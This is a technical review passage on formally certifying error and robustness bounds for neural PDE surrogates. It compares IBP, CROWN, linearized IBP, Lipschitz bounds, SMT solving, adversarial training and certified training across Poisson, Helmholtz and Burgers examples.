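In the function-space version of IBP, each hidden quantity has a lower curve $\underline{z}$ and an upper curve $\overline{z}$. To get the largest possible integral, the verifier takes the upper curve wherever the kernel is positive and the lower curve wherever it is negative. Write $\kappa^+$ for the positive part of the kernel and $\kappa^-$ for the negative part, so that $\kappa = \kappa^+ + \kappa^-$. Then

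$$\overline{y}(x) = b + \int \big[\kappa^+(x-s)\,\overline{z}(s) + \kappa^-(x-s)\,\underline{z}(s)\big]\,ds,$$

and swapping $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ gives the lower curve. The same formula with $\kappa'$ in place of $\kappa$ bounds the slope of the new curve, which the next layer's integration needs.

A simple kernel shows both the method and its weakness. Let $\kappa(t) = 2\cos(2\pi t)$, which passes waves with one cycle across the domain and removes everything else. If each input value can change by up to 0.001 in either direction, the perturbation that changes the output most is a square wave with the same sign as the kernel. Since $\int|\kappa| = 4/\pi$, it changes the output by up to 0.00127, and IBP gives exactly this value.

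A second, identical layer leaves the first layer's output unchanged, because that output is already a one-cycle wave. The true limit is therefore still 0.00127. But IBP keeps only the limits at each position, not the fact that the perturbation must be a one-cycle wave, so it multiplies by $4/\pi$ again and gets 0.00162. After ten such layers, its bound is 0.0112, almost nine times the true limit.

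### CROWN with a local and a kernel coefficient

CROWN avoids this loss by expressing the output in terms of earlier layers. In a Fourier layer, the output at $x$ depends on the previous layer in two ways, through its value at $x$ and through the integral over all positions. The bound therefore has the form

$$u(x) \;\le\; d + p\,z(x) + \int c(s)\,z(s)\,ds,$$

with a constant $d$, a local coefficient $p$ and a kernel coefficient $c(s)$. The calculation starts at the network's output with $p = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 0$, and works backwards. For a layer $y(s) = Wz(s) + b + \int \kappa(s-t)z(t)\,dt$ with a single channel, substitution gives

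$$p_{\text{new}} = Wp, \qquad c_{\text{new}}(t) = Wc(t) + \kappa(x-t)\,p + \int \kappa(s-t)\,c(s)\,ds,$$

and the bias $b$ adds $pb + b\int c(s)\,ds$ to the constant. Activations work as in ordinary CROWN, except that the verifier chooses between the upper and lower line separately at each position. When it reaches the input, it inserts the highest allowed load wherever a coefficient is positive and the lowest wherever one is negative.

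With the one-wave kernel, $c$ equals $\kappa(x-t)$ after one backward step. After two steps it is $\int \kappa(s-t)\kappa(x-s)\,ds$, which also equals $\kappa(x-t)$. CROWN's bound therefore stays at 0.00127 for any number of layers.

The final step allows the load to jump between its limits at any point, although no load in the set can. The slope limit only helps control the integration error.

CROWN takes much more computation than IBP because it runs a separate backward pass for each output position. On the string, that means a million passes, each over a million cells. With $Q$ cells along each of $d$ axes, the work grows like $Q^{2d}\log Q$, compared with $Q^d\log Q$ for IBP.

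Both methods leave one gap, because they bound the output at the nodes and the certificate has to cover the positions between them. If the output's slope never exceeds $M_j$ in cell $j$, then for any $x$ in that cell

$$\underline{u}(x_j) - M_j(x-x_j) \;\le\; u(x) \;\le\; \overline{u}(x_j) + M_j(x-x_j).$$

The forward IBP pass supplies $M_j$. With a million cells, an output slope of 1 adds only about 0.000002 to the distance between the two curves.

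### Two dimensions

A grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells is too large for CROWN, so Hsiang and colleagues use a different way of keeping track of cancellations. They split the output for a perturbed input $a_0 + h$ into three parts:

$$F(a_0 + h) = F(a_0) + Th + \rho(h).$$

Here $T$ is a linear operator that gives the network's first-order response to the perturbation, and $\rho$ is the remainder. At each activation, the verifier fixes a slope $D$ for each cell and writes $\sigma(z+e) - \sigma(z) = De + r$. The terms $De$ combine from layer to layer into $T$, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Only the small remainders $r$ pass through the network as plain intervals. The verifier does all this in a forward pass.

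If $T$ consists of a local coefficient $p$ and a kernel $K$, and the perturbation never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|Th(x)| \le \varepsilon\Big(|p(x)| + \Big(\int K(x,s)^2\,ds\Big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

For the one-wave kernel this gives a bound of 0.00141, somewhat looser than the exact 0.00127. But the inequality holds without any limit on the perturbation's slope, so these certificates cover every perturbation of at most 0.001, however jagged.

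The second change is that the verifier bounds the unperturbed fields in each cell by surfaces fitted to the cell's four corners, instead of by flat limits. This is because cells in two dimensions have to be much wider, and a field can vary noticeably within one.

The two changes tighten the certificate much more together than either does alone. For the two-dimensional Poisson equation, the certified width is 0.1275 with neither change, 0.0401 with fitted surfaces alone, 0.0873 with the linear response alone, and 0.00046 with both. The widths with only one change add up almost exactly to the width with neither, which suggests that the looseness has two separate sources and each change removes one.

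### How tight are the bounds?

The table shows results for perturbations of up to 0.001, all computed on one NVIDIA B300 graphics processor. The width is the greatest distance between the upper and lower output curves. The perturbed input is the forcing for Poisson and Helmholtz and the initial velocity for Burgers.

| Problem | Method | Certified width | Sampled width | Ratio | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
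| Poisson, 1D | IBP | 0.00536 | 0.000096 | 56 | 0.55 s | 3.8 GiB |
| Poisson, 1D | CROWN | 0.00047 | 0.000096 | 4.9 | 31 min | 18.7 GiB |
| Helmholtz | IBP | 0.161 | 0.0997 | 1.6 | 0.08 s | 1.2 GiB |
| Helmholtz | CROWN | 0.137 | 0.0997 | 1.4 | 4 min | 9.1 GiB |
| Poisson, 2D | Linearized IBP | 0.00046 | 0.000062 | 7.5 | 10 s | 148 GiB |
| Burgers | Linearized IBP | 0.0247 | 0.0051 | 4.9 | 2 min | 126 GiB |

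The sampled widths are also rigorous, because Hsiang and colleagues used the verifier to enclose the two outputs that differed most in each search. Each network's true width therefore lies between its values in the two columns, apart from rounding.

The search accounts for some of the gap, and probably for most of it in the Helmholtz case. It tried only mixtures of waves whose coefficients add up to at most 0.001, so no perturbation contained more than 0.001 of the resonant wave. A square wave of height 0.001 contains 0.00127 of it. Over all perturbations of at most 0.001, the exact solution has a width of 0.127, and square waves with slightly rounded corners should come close to that while staying within the slope limits. CROWN's width of 0.137 is therefore only about 7% above what even a perfect network could need.

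Relative to the exact widths, the certified widths are looser for Poisson. A perfect network would need a width of 0.00025 for the string and about 0.00015 for the membrane, and the certified widths are roughly two and three times as large, respectively.

Standard verifiers work on the network's own grid and are much faster in one dimension:

| Problem | Network's grid | CROWN on the grid | Time | Best function-space width |
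|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | 64 | 0.00040 | 0.36 s | 0.00047 |
| Helmholtz | 64 | 0.127 | 0.15 s | 0.137 |
| Poisson, 2D | 32 × 32 | 0.0422 | 1.9 s | 0.00046 |
| Burgers | 16 × 17 | 4.24 | 0.31 s | 0.0247 |

In the last two rows the function-space bounds are about 90 and 170 times tighter, mostly because the method tracks the linear response, not because it works in function space. Without the linear response, it gives 0.0401 and 4.29, about the same as CROWN on the grid. A grid verifier could presumably track the linear response too.

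The two kinds of verifier also certify different operators. The grid verifier bounds the 64-point network and can miss perturbations that occur between grid points. The function-space verifier bounds the operator that uses exact integrals. A deployed network runs on a grid and computes sums, so the function-space certificate covers its outputs only if someone also bounds the difference between those sums and the integrals.

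### From movement to error

All these widths measure how far the output can move, not how wrong it is. The three-term sum from earlier turns them into error bounds. For the string it gave 0.0168, but this is only an illustration, because the clean error bound of 0.0162 and the width of 0.00047, both for the original load $a_0$, come from different networks. The bound comes from a four-channel tanh network and the width from an eight-channel ReLU network. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so it is unsuitable for certifying a residual. CROWN also works with tanh, so a single tanh network could have both certificates, but its width might not be 0.00047.

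The bound of 0.0168 is about half of the deepest sag. Nearly all of it is the clean error, so a larger perturbation set would add little. If the network's width grew in proportion, perturbations ten times as large would raise the bound to about 0.022. The middle term tends to be an overestimate because it uses the full distance between the two curves, while the original output lies between them, often near the middle.

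But a certificate centred on one load $a_0$ covers only a small set of loads around it, so it doesn't show how large the error is across the whole range. The tanh network's largest error is 0.0031 on $a_0$, but over 200 test loads its largest error averages 0.0135 and its relative $L^2$ error averages 58%.

The table applies the same sum to all four problems.

| Problem | Original error | Network's change | True change | Sum | Size of the original solution |
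|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | 0.0162 | 0.00047 | 0.000125 | 0.0168 | 0.032 |
| Poisson, 2D | 0.372 | 0.00046 | 0.00007 | 0.372 | 0.051 |
| Helmholtz | 18.03 | 0.137 | 0.064 | 18.2 | 0.0027 |
| Burgers ($L^2$) | 1.02 | 0.025 | 0.105 | 1.15 | 0.79 |

Burgers is the only equation for which both certificates cover the same network. Its entry for the true change comes from treating the network's original output as an approximate solution of the perturbed problem. The initial error then rises by at most 0.001, and multiplying this by the growth factor of 105 gives 0.105.

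For Helmholtz, the sum is useless for two reasons. First, the resonant stability constant inflates the clean error bound to 18.03. Second, the sum adds the network's and the true solution's responses to the resonant wave instead of letting them cancel. Even if a better method replaced the clean error bound with the actual error, 0.0007, the sum would still be 0.20, three times the largest solution in the set.

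Bounding the residual over the whole set could avoid this second problem. The residual measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, so for a perfect network it is zero for every load, however much the solution changes. Hsiang and colleagues certify residuals only for a fixed input. Extending this to a set would require bounds on how much perturbations change the output's second derivatives, and the stability constant would still multiply any remaining residual.

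### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant can also bound how much the network's output changes. Unlike a CROWN certificate around one load, a global Lipschitz constant holds around every load. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants.

For a single-channel Fourier layer, the constant in the maximum norm is at most $|W| + \int|\kappa|$. In the $L^2$ norm, it is the largest factor by which the layer multiplies any wave. ReLU and tanh never have a slope above 1, so they don't increase the product. For ten copies of the one-wave layer, the $L^2$ constant is 1 and the maximum-norm constant is 11.2, the same overestimate as IBP gives. The choice of norm can therefore matter a great deal, but an $L^2$ constant limits only the average movement, so it could allow a local spike.

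A global constant has to hold for even the most sensitive input. If a ReLU neuron is off for every load in a set, CROWN can drop it, but the product still includes the neuron's full weight.

In a DeepONet, only the branch network takes the load as input, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the branch's constant times the largest Euclidean length of the trunk's output vector at any position. This bound treats the load as a vector of sensor readings, so a change of 0.001 at each of 100 sensors has length 0.01.

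*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* bounds a DeepONet more directly by passing intervals for the readings through the branch with IBP or CROWN, while the positions stay exact. The usual alternative is to search for the smallest and largest output at each mesh point, which takes 2,000 searches for a mesh of 1,000 points and gives only a lower bound on the spread. The paper also tests networks that learn to output two limits. Those limits are not proven, and without an extra penalty in training, the lower one can end up above the upper one.

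The third term of the sum needs a Lipschitz constant for the true solution, and this constant depends on which inputs vary. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that when a coefficient is among the inputs, the bound generally depends on the size of the other inputs. Suppose the string has tension $c$, so that $-c\,u'' = a$. Raising $c$ from 1 to 1.01 reduces the deepest sag by 0.0012 under a uniform load of 1 and by 0.12 under a load of 100. A single constant for the tension therefore works only if the set also limits the load.

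Many theorems about Lipschitz operators address how well a network can approximate the operator, not how to certify a given network over a set of inputs. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) proves that for any error tolerance, some DeepONet meets it. *Deep Operator Network Approximation Rates for Lipschitz Operators* (Schwab, Stein and Zech, 2023) derives how quickly the achievable error falls as the network grows when the target operator is Lipschitz.

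Work on controlling PDEs uses similar results. *Gain-Only Neural Operators for PDE Backstepping* (2024) proves that, for any desired accuracy, there is a Lipschitz neural operator that approximates a controller's settings for every coefficient function within given size and slope limits. *Approximate Feedback Linearization for a Nonlinear Hyperbolic PDE Class* (2026) derives Lipschitz constants for an exact control operator, but calls the bound "qualitative" because it is meant to establish the continuity that such an existence theorem needs. These results cover whole sets of inputs, but none checks a trained network.

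In principle, a user could cover the whole range of loads by certifying the error at many sample loads and using Lipschitz constants to bound it in the gaps between them. But the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of coefficients that vary. The string's training loads have 30 random coefficients, of which about six are large enough to matter much. Ten values of each of those six would make a million sample loads. At 29 seconds per error certificate, checking them one after another would take about eleven months, and the gaps would still be wide.

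### Exact proofs for tiny networks

A satisfiability solver can cover a much larger set than a band of 0.001 if the network is small enough. Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, point out that on a fixed grid, a trained Fourier layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. A Fourier neural operator with ReLU activations is therefore piecewise linear, and the solver Z3 can analyze it exactly.

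Ten networks with 85 to 117 parameters each were trained to predict how a chemical's concentration changes as it flows, spreads and decays. The allowed inputs were all lists of 8, 16 or 32 grid values between 0 and 5 in which neighbouring values differ by at most 15 divided by the number of grid points. The solver Z3 then checked whether any allowed input with every value at least 0.1 could produce a negative output.

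Of the six networks without ReLU, Z3 proved two safe and found negative outputs in the other four. Of the four with ReLU, it found a negative output in one and ran out of time on the other three. A gradient search found negative outputs in all four of these. With 16 ReLU neurons, even a network this small can have up to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ combinations of on and off to consider.

A proof of positivity doesn't bound the solution error, since a badly wrong output can still be positive. A violation does prove an error, because true concentrations never become negative. The lowest output that the gradient search found was −0.577, so that output is wrong by at least 0.577. For all ten networks, Z3 also found inputs that make the average concentration rise, by 0.12 to 0.64. The true average can't rise, so these outputs are wrong by at least that much on average.

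### Checking each output instead

Another way to handle many inputs is to certify each answer as the network produces it, rather than certify the whole set at once. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (2025) bounds the error using only point values of the approximation and makes no assumptions about the network or its training. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) computes intervals that contain the exact solution at chosen points, for a class of piecewise-linear networks on a mesh. It presents these networks as a way to produce approximations for many parameter values, which can then be certified or corrected.

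Dovelos's checker for the heart-catheter problem takes about a second, while the surrogates that predict coefficients for precomputed shapes take about a millisecond per answer. For the surrogate with two inputs, the electrode's length and the ratio of two conductivities, the certified impedance intervals were at most 0.002% wide inside the training range. Outside it, they were still valid but 0.3% to 25% wide.

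Neural operators did much worse, even when Dovelos trained one on the checker's grid to avoid errors from moving between grids. Its typical error on one test input was 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt potential, but on all the test inputs within the training range, the certified intervals were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance. The checker's bound depends on the electric field, and some of the grid's cells are a nanometre thick. An error that differs by 0.1 millivolts across such a cell creates a false field of 100,000 volts per metre.

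## Can training reduce the worst case, and does it make certificates tighter?

The methods so far bound or measure the error of a finished network. A designer can also try to reduce the worst error during training. *Adversarial training* repeatedly searches for inputs that cause large errors and trains the network on them. Perturbing a PDE input changes the solution, so each perturbed input needs a new target.

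### Training where the network and solver disagree

Sun starts with a trained Fourier neural operator and repeats two steps. First, with the weights frozen, an attack moves each input in a batch to a nearby one that maximizes $D_{\text{new}}$, the distance from the recomputed solution. Then the network trains on the moved inputs, paired with the solver's solutions for them.

The attack follows the gradient of half the squared error. If $e$ is the current error and $J_F$ and $J_G$ are the Jacobians of the network and the solver, this gradient is

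$$J_F^{\top}e - J_G^{\top}e.$$

The second term requires differentiating through the solver. A shortcut drops that term to save compute. It still reruns the solver at every step, but the search ignores how the true solution changes with the input. On Burgers, the shortcut fails as an attack. Compared with the unperturbed inputs, it lowered the original network's mean squared error by 10%, while the full gradient raised it by 166%. The shortcut can still help in training, because each new input comes with its correct solution.

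For comparison, Sun also trained a network on randomly perturbed inputs with recomputed solutions. The table gives root-mean-square errors for Burgers' equation, where the initial velocity ranges from 0 to 1. "Attacked" is the error under the most damaging of seven attacks, which was the full-gradient attack in every row. The shifted inputs come from different distributions than the original training data.

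| Training | Familiar inputs, clean | Attacked | Shifted inputs, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0101 | 0.0165 | 0.0299 | 0.0382 |
| Attack on $D_{\text{own}}$ | 0.0010 | 0.0045 | 0.0225 | 0.0295 |
| Attack on $D_{\text{new}}$, no solver gradient | 0.0016 | 0.0054 | 0.0215 | 0.0281 |
| Attack on $D_{\text{new}}$, full gradient | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.0117 | 0.0165 |
| Random perturbations | 0.0008 | 0.0026 | 0.0199 | 0.0277 |

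The original network is a weak baseline, because the others had extra training on new inputs. Under attack, the network trained with full gradients had a 40% lower error on shifted inputs than the one trained on random perturbations, but a higher error on familiar inputs. The attack more than tripled the latter's error there, but that error started so low that it was still the lowest of all the networks.

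These networks were not all trained for the same time. In a separate comparison with 7.4 hours of training for each method, the average relative error on shifted inputs was 4.3% with attacks on $D_{\text{own}}$, 4.0% with attacks on $D_{\text{new}}$ that did not use the solver's gradient, and 2.3% with attacks on $D_{\text{new}}$ that did.

The gain was smaller for Darcy flow. When the attacker could switch 437 cells, full-gradient training reduced the worst attacked error from 0.00086 to 0.00052, but training on random perturbations reduced it to 0.00056. Training on random perturbations also cut the clean error from 0.00025 to 0.00015, while full-gradient training left it unchanged. Under six of the eight attacks in this test, the network with full-gradient training had a larger error than the original network. It did best only when the comparison used each network's worst attack.

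For Navier–Stokes, Sun completed six rounds and compared the result only with the original network. The average error fell on 1,015 of 1,442 shifted data sets. In a group of 482 data sets drawn from Gaussian random fields, it fell on 366. Sun also reports a subset of 402 from this group, in which the error fell on 364, so it fell on only two of the 80 data sets outside the subset.

### The price of the solver's gradient

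For Burgers' equation, one pass through the training data took 10.5 seconds with random perturbations, 59 seconds with attacks that reran the solver, and 178 seconds with attacks that used the solver's gradient. For Darcy flow, using the gradient added only about 10% to the time, because the equation is steady and has no time steps to backpropagate through.

A time-dependent solver normally discards each state after computing the next one. To differentiate the final state, the program works backwards through every step and needs the earlier states. Storing one field for the 4,001 states of a Navier–Stokes run takes about 1 GiB per input, and a three-dimensional grid of the same resolution would take 250 GiB. To save memory, the program can store some states and recompute the rest. For the Burgers equation, this reduced memory use from 7.2 to 0.9 GiB but increased the time per pass by at least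 half.

Sun estimates that one pass through 1,150 Navier–Stokes training inputs takes 21 hours on a single V100 graphics processor, so 500 passes would take 446 days. Engineers whose solver already has an *adjoint*, a companion program that computes gradients with respect to the solver's inputs, may be able to use that instead. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time would take 131,072 solver runs per attack step on a 256 × 256 grid.

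### StablePDENet and the physics loss

Training without calling the solver avoids this computation. StablePDENet, which Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2026, also trains a neural operator on perturbed inputs, but according to Sun, its original version uses a physics loss. This measures how badly the network's output violates the equation and its boundary conditions.

Sun objects that a small residual is weaker evidence than a small distance from the solver's output, and that the loss cannot be computed for time-dependent operators that return only the final state. Sun also rejects StablePDENet's measure of stability, which is the network's own largest gain.

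Near a resonance, a small residual is especially weak evidence that the error is small. In Hsiang and colleagues' Helmholtz problem, $k^2 = (8\pi)^2 - 0.02$, so the resonant wave is $\cos(8\pi x)$. An error of $0.1\cos(8\pi x)$ leaves a residual of size $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$, while an error of $0.1\cos(2\pi x)$ leaves one of size $0.1 \times |(2\pi)^2 - k^2| \approx 59$. A physics loss therefore barely penalizes the resonant error, and an attack that maximizes the residual will usually find other errors instead.

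But the physics loss gives the network the right target, because it is computed with the perturbed input and is zero only for the solution to that input. Where the stability constant is modest, a small residual also guarantees a small error. Lowering the largest residual helps certification too, because many verifiers bound that quantity.

Sun says that the physics-loss method was much less effective than direct solver supervision for Darcy flow. This is true on shifted inputs, where attacks raised the physics-trained network's loss by 2.3 times as much as the full-gradient network's. On familiar inputs, the worst attacked errors were close, at 0.00056 and 0.00052, and the physics-trained network had the lower clean error. Sun's baseline tests only the use of residuals to find inputs, not the complete StablePDENet method. The comparison also doesn't cover the term for the residual's sensitivity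 that a later version of StablePDENet adds.

### Active learning and a denoiser

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues combined a new way of choosing training data with a change to the network. They used a DeepONet for the Burgers equation and limited each method to 600 solver runs for generating training data.

The first part, *active learning*, begins with 50 smooth initial velocities. In each round, the program searches for bumps that damage the current network's prediction. It then adds 20 new inputs, some smooth and some with bumps near the weak points, and recomputes the solution for each. If the clean error rises by more than 10%, the next round includes more smooth inputs.

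The second part is a *denoiser* in front of the network. It compresses the 64 input values to 32 numbers, expands them back to 64, and blends the result with the original input. Training determines the strength of the blend.

| Training data | Denoiser | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs | No | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% with random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth inputs | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% |
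| Active learning | No | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Random bumps alone reduced the attacked error by 63%. Active learning reduced it further, but it added about 28 rounds of 100 passes each through the data, while the networks without it had only 200 passes. If each round continued from the previous weights, longer training could explain part of the improvement.

The denoiser clearly helped in this experiment, but the reason is uncertain. Roy and colleagues say that it filters out high-frequency perturbations, but the bumps are too smooth for that explanation. More than 99% of a bump's squared size lies in its constant part and its first four waves, and the ordinary training inputs are also built from four waves. Removing the bump would also be a mistake, since the correct solution changes with it.

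The last row is hard to accept as a worst case because its error is lower than the clean error. The attacker can choose a bump of height zero, so on the same test inputs the worst error must be at least as high as the clean error. Either the two figures come from different inputs, the search missed the worst bump, or it maximized some other quantity.

The search could query the complete network, including the denoiser, so the attacker had some access to the defence. But the final test used the same kind of search and the same family of bumps as active learning did. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tests with gradient attacks are needed. They also report single training runs on one equation. Since the bumps have a fixed width and vary only in position and height, a much more thorough test could try 61 heights at each of the 64 grid points, which would take 3,904 solver runs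 per initial velocity.

### A PINN with a lower certified residual

Neither study shows whether such training also improves a certificate. Eiras and colleagues tested this for a PINN, using a training method that Shekarpaz and colleagues proposed in 2022. Its attack moves a training point by up to 0.05 in space and time, to where the residual is larger. This doesn't require a solver, because the correct residual is zero everywhere. The equation and its data stay fixed, so this training doesn't make the PINN robust to a different initial velocity.

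They applied it to the Burgers equation and certified the result with ∂-CROWN. The original figures are squared values, and the table gives their square roots. For the ends, it gives the larger of the two values.

| Quantity | Ordinary training, sampled | Certified | Adversarial training, sampled | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.134 | 0.321 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| Error at the start | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 | 0.0029 |
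| Error at the ends | 0.00028 | 0.00097 | 0.00048 | 0.00058 |

Both the sampled and the certified residual fell by about half. The certified value is still roughly two and a half times the sampled one, so the certificate improved but did not become tighter in relative terms. At the ends, the sampled error rose while the certified bound fell.

The certified residual fell by 0.166, but the certified initial error rose by 0.0012. A bound on the solution error has to include both, so it would improve unless its formula weighted the initial error more than about 130 times as heavily as the residual.

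Certification also seems to have needed fewer splits. Eiras and colleagues list 125,000 splits for the adversarially trained network and two million for the ordinary one, whose bound was still 3.6 after about 130,000. However, they list the same run time of 280,000 seconds for both networks, although 130,000 splits took only 10,000 seconds on the ordinary one. One of the listed figures may be a mistake. A separate plot of the first 125,000 splits does show the bound converging faster after adversarial training.

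This is one pair of networks for one equation. Eiras and colleagues couldn't train the Schrödinger network stably with the same method.

### Why a robust network can have a loose certificate

A certified bound is the true worst case plus the verifier's overestimate. Training against attacks targets only the true worst case. The overestimate depends on how the weights produce the output, so two networks with identical outputs can have very different certificates.

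Take the earlier two-neuron network, $\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x)$, whose output lies between 0 and 0.300. Add two neurons that cancel:

$$v(x) = \tanh(2x) - \tanh(x) + 10\tanh(x) - 10\tanh(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every $x$, so no attack can distinguish them. IBP bounds each neuron separately, and its interval widens from $[-0.762, 0.964]$ to $[-8.38, 8.58]$. CROWN uses an upper line for one of the added neurons and a lower line for the other, so their contributions don't fully cancel in its bounds either, and its interval widens from $[-0.069, 0.420]$ to $[-0.83, 1.36]$. Software could easily merge two identical neurons, but a trained network can contain many large contributions that nearly cancel and are much harder to simplify.

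Sun's Darcy results show another way for attack results and certificates to diverge. Full-gradient training cut the damage from attacks on shifted inputs to less than a fifth of its original value, but the error operator's largest local gain rose by 85%, meaning the error became more sensitive in some direction. Any certificate based on a Lipschitz constant for the error would have to cover that direction, so the best possible constant could have increased.

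### Training on the bound itself

*Certified training* addresses the overestimate by including the verifier's bound in the training loss. Gowal and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2018 using IBP, which is convenient because it needs only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The IBP bound would penalize the two cancelling neurons above, even though they have no effect on the output.

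For a PINN, the program could bound the residual on small pieces of the domain and train the network to reduce the largest bounds. This would favour weights for which a verifier can compute tight bounds. However, the bounds would probably start out extremely loose. On the ordinary Burgers network, IBP's bound on the residual was still 53 after five million splits. Training on such a bound could push the network towards small weights and a flat output long before it learned the solution.

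The choice of bound matters even more for a neural operator. Penalizing the certified spread of its outputs over a perturbation set rewards a network that doesn't respond to its input. The loss should instead include a certified residual or error for every input in the set, because both are zero for a perfect network.

### The cost of a small Lipschitz constant

A designer can also limit the network's sensitivity, for example by rescaling a layer's weights whenever that layer's Lipschitz constant exceeds a set limit. The product of the layers' limits then bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input, without a separate verifier. Roy and colleagues suggest Lipschitz-constrained networks as a future way to obtain provable bounds.

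For the string, a limit of 1 is well above what the network needs, because the exact solution operator has a Lipschitz constant of 1/8 in the maximum norm. For the Helmholtz equation at $k = 6.28$, however, the forcings $\cos(2\pi x)$ and $-\cos(2\pi x)$ differ by at most 2, but their solutions have amplitudes of about 25 and −25 and differ by about 50. If the network's constant is 10, its two outputs can differ by at most 20. At least one of them must therefore be wrong by about 15 or more, which is 60% of the solution's size, however much data the network is trained on.

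Sun's experiment with unperturbed targets had a similar effect on Burgers. After the network was trained not to react to perturbations, attacks raised its loss nearly five times as much as they raised the original network's. On Darcy flow, the same kind of training more than halved the damage, perhaps because the random changes to the ground barely altered the true solution, so the old target was still nearly right.

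The limit must therefore be at least as large as the true solution's sensitivity over the intended inputs. If only a few known directions are sensitive, a designer could handle them outside the network. For the Helmholtz equation at $k = 6.28$, a formula could compute the response to $\cos(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(2\pi x)$ exactly, leaving the network to predict the rest. The remaining solution operator has a Lipschitz constant of only about 0.025 in the $L^2$ norm, so a tight limit on the network would no longer keep it from being accurate.

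## How far do certificates scale, and what do they leave uncovered?

The largest network that Hsiang and colleagues certified is a weather model with 572.5 million weights. But the networks for which they bounded the effect of input changes had only one or two Fourier layers and at most 16 channels. The number of weights matters less than the depth of the network, the number of dimensions and the length of any simulation that runs forward in time.

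### Looseness multiplies with depth

Take a network in which each layer turns a pair of numbers by 45 degrees:

$$(z_1, z_2) \;\mapsto\; \left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, and both inputs can change by up to 0.001. After one layer, each number can change by up to 0.00141, and interval bound propagation (IBP) gives exactly this limit. Two layers rotate the pair by 90 degrees, which only swaps the numbers and flips a sign, so the true limit is 0.001 again. IBP gives 0.002 because it treats the first layer's two outputs as if they could reach their extremes together, which no input can cause.

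| Layers | True limit | IBP limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00141 | 0.00141 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.256 |

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for linear layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$. The true limits come from $|W_L \cdots W_1|$ and the IBP limits from $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|$, where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. Multiplying the matrices first lets positive and negative terms cancel.

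IBP limits grow much faster in wide networks. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that a random rotation of $n$ numbers multiplies them by about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. For 384 numbers, the width of the weather model's layers, the factor is 15.6. After eight such rotations, the IBP limit for a change of 0.001 is about 3.6 million, while the true limit is about 0.016. The weather model's layers aren't random rotations, so its figures would differ.

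Its layers also normalize their values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose each value is uncertain by 1% of a standard deviation. For a value three standard deviations from the mean, Hsiang and colleagues' rule gives an uncertainty of about 5% after normalization, because it allows for worst-case errors in the value, the mean and the standard deviation at once. Applying the rule three times in a row increases the uncertainty from 1% to about 180%.

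Some methods avoid the growth in linear layers by tracking how quantities depend on one another, as CROWN does. Krukowski and colleagues adapt *affine arithmetic*, which writes every quantity as a linear function of the original unknowns, so linear layers add no looseness. For each nonlinear activation, the method adds a new unknown to represent the error of a linear approximation. The weather model has about a million grid points, 384 channels and eight layers, so this could add about three billion unknowns. Hsiang and colleagues' linear-response method avoids the memory these would require, but its remainder intervals can grow from layer to layer, as in IBP.

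This growth is the stated reason that the eight-layer weather model was not certified against input perturbations. The growth matters less with a fixed input, because the only uncertainty then comes from the verifier's approximations, which more precise computation can reduce. In one test with fixed inputs, a crude integration rule gave an output interval 0.000006 wide for a one-layer network with four channels. For a two-layer network with 32 channels, the interval was 0.033 wide, even though the calculation ran ten times as long. The Gauss–Legendre rule makes both widths negligible, apart from rounding. No integration rule can reduce an input perturbation of 0.001, because the perturbation is part of the property being certified.

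Training on IBP bounds can tighten them, but it restricts the network. Mao and colleagues show that if IBP is exact on two linear layers with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, typically only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely, or 15 of 64 when $d=8$. In their experiments on image classifiers, widening the networks improved certified accuracy, but deepening them did not.

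### More dimensions

Function-space CROWN's computation grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, so Hsiang and colleagues did not run it in two dimensions.

Certifying the string with a million cells took 31 minutes. Based on the growth formula alone, a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 cells would take eight or nine hours, which is long but possible. But these cells are 512 times as wide as the string's, so a load with a slope of 6 changes by 0.003 across one of them, three times the perturbation. A grid with cells as narrow as the string's would take more than 60 million years.

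Linearized IBP takes much less computation because its work grows only slightly faster than the number of cells. However, Hsiang and colleagues report 148 GiB of memory for the two-dimensional Poisson problem in one table and 18.5 GiB in another, for the same grid and certified width. Even if the lower figure is right, adding a third dimension at the same resolution would multiply the number of cells by 2,048 and raise memory use to about 37 TiB.

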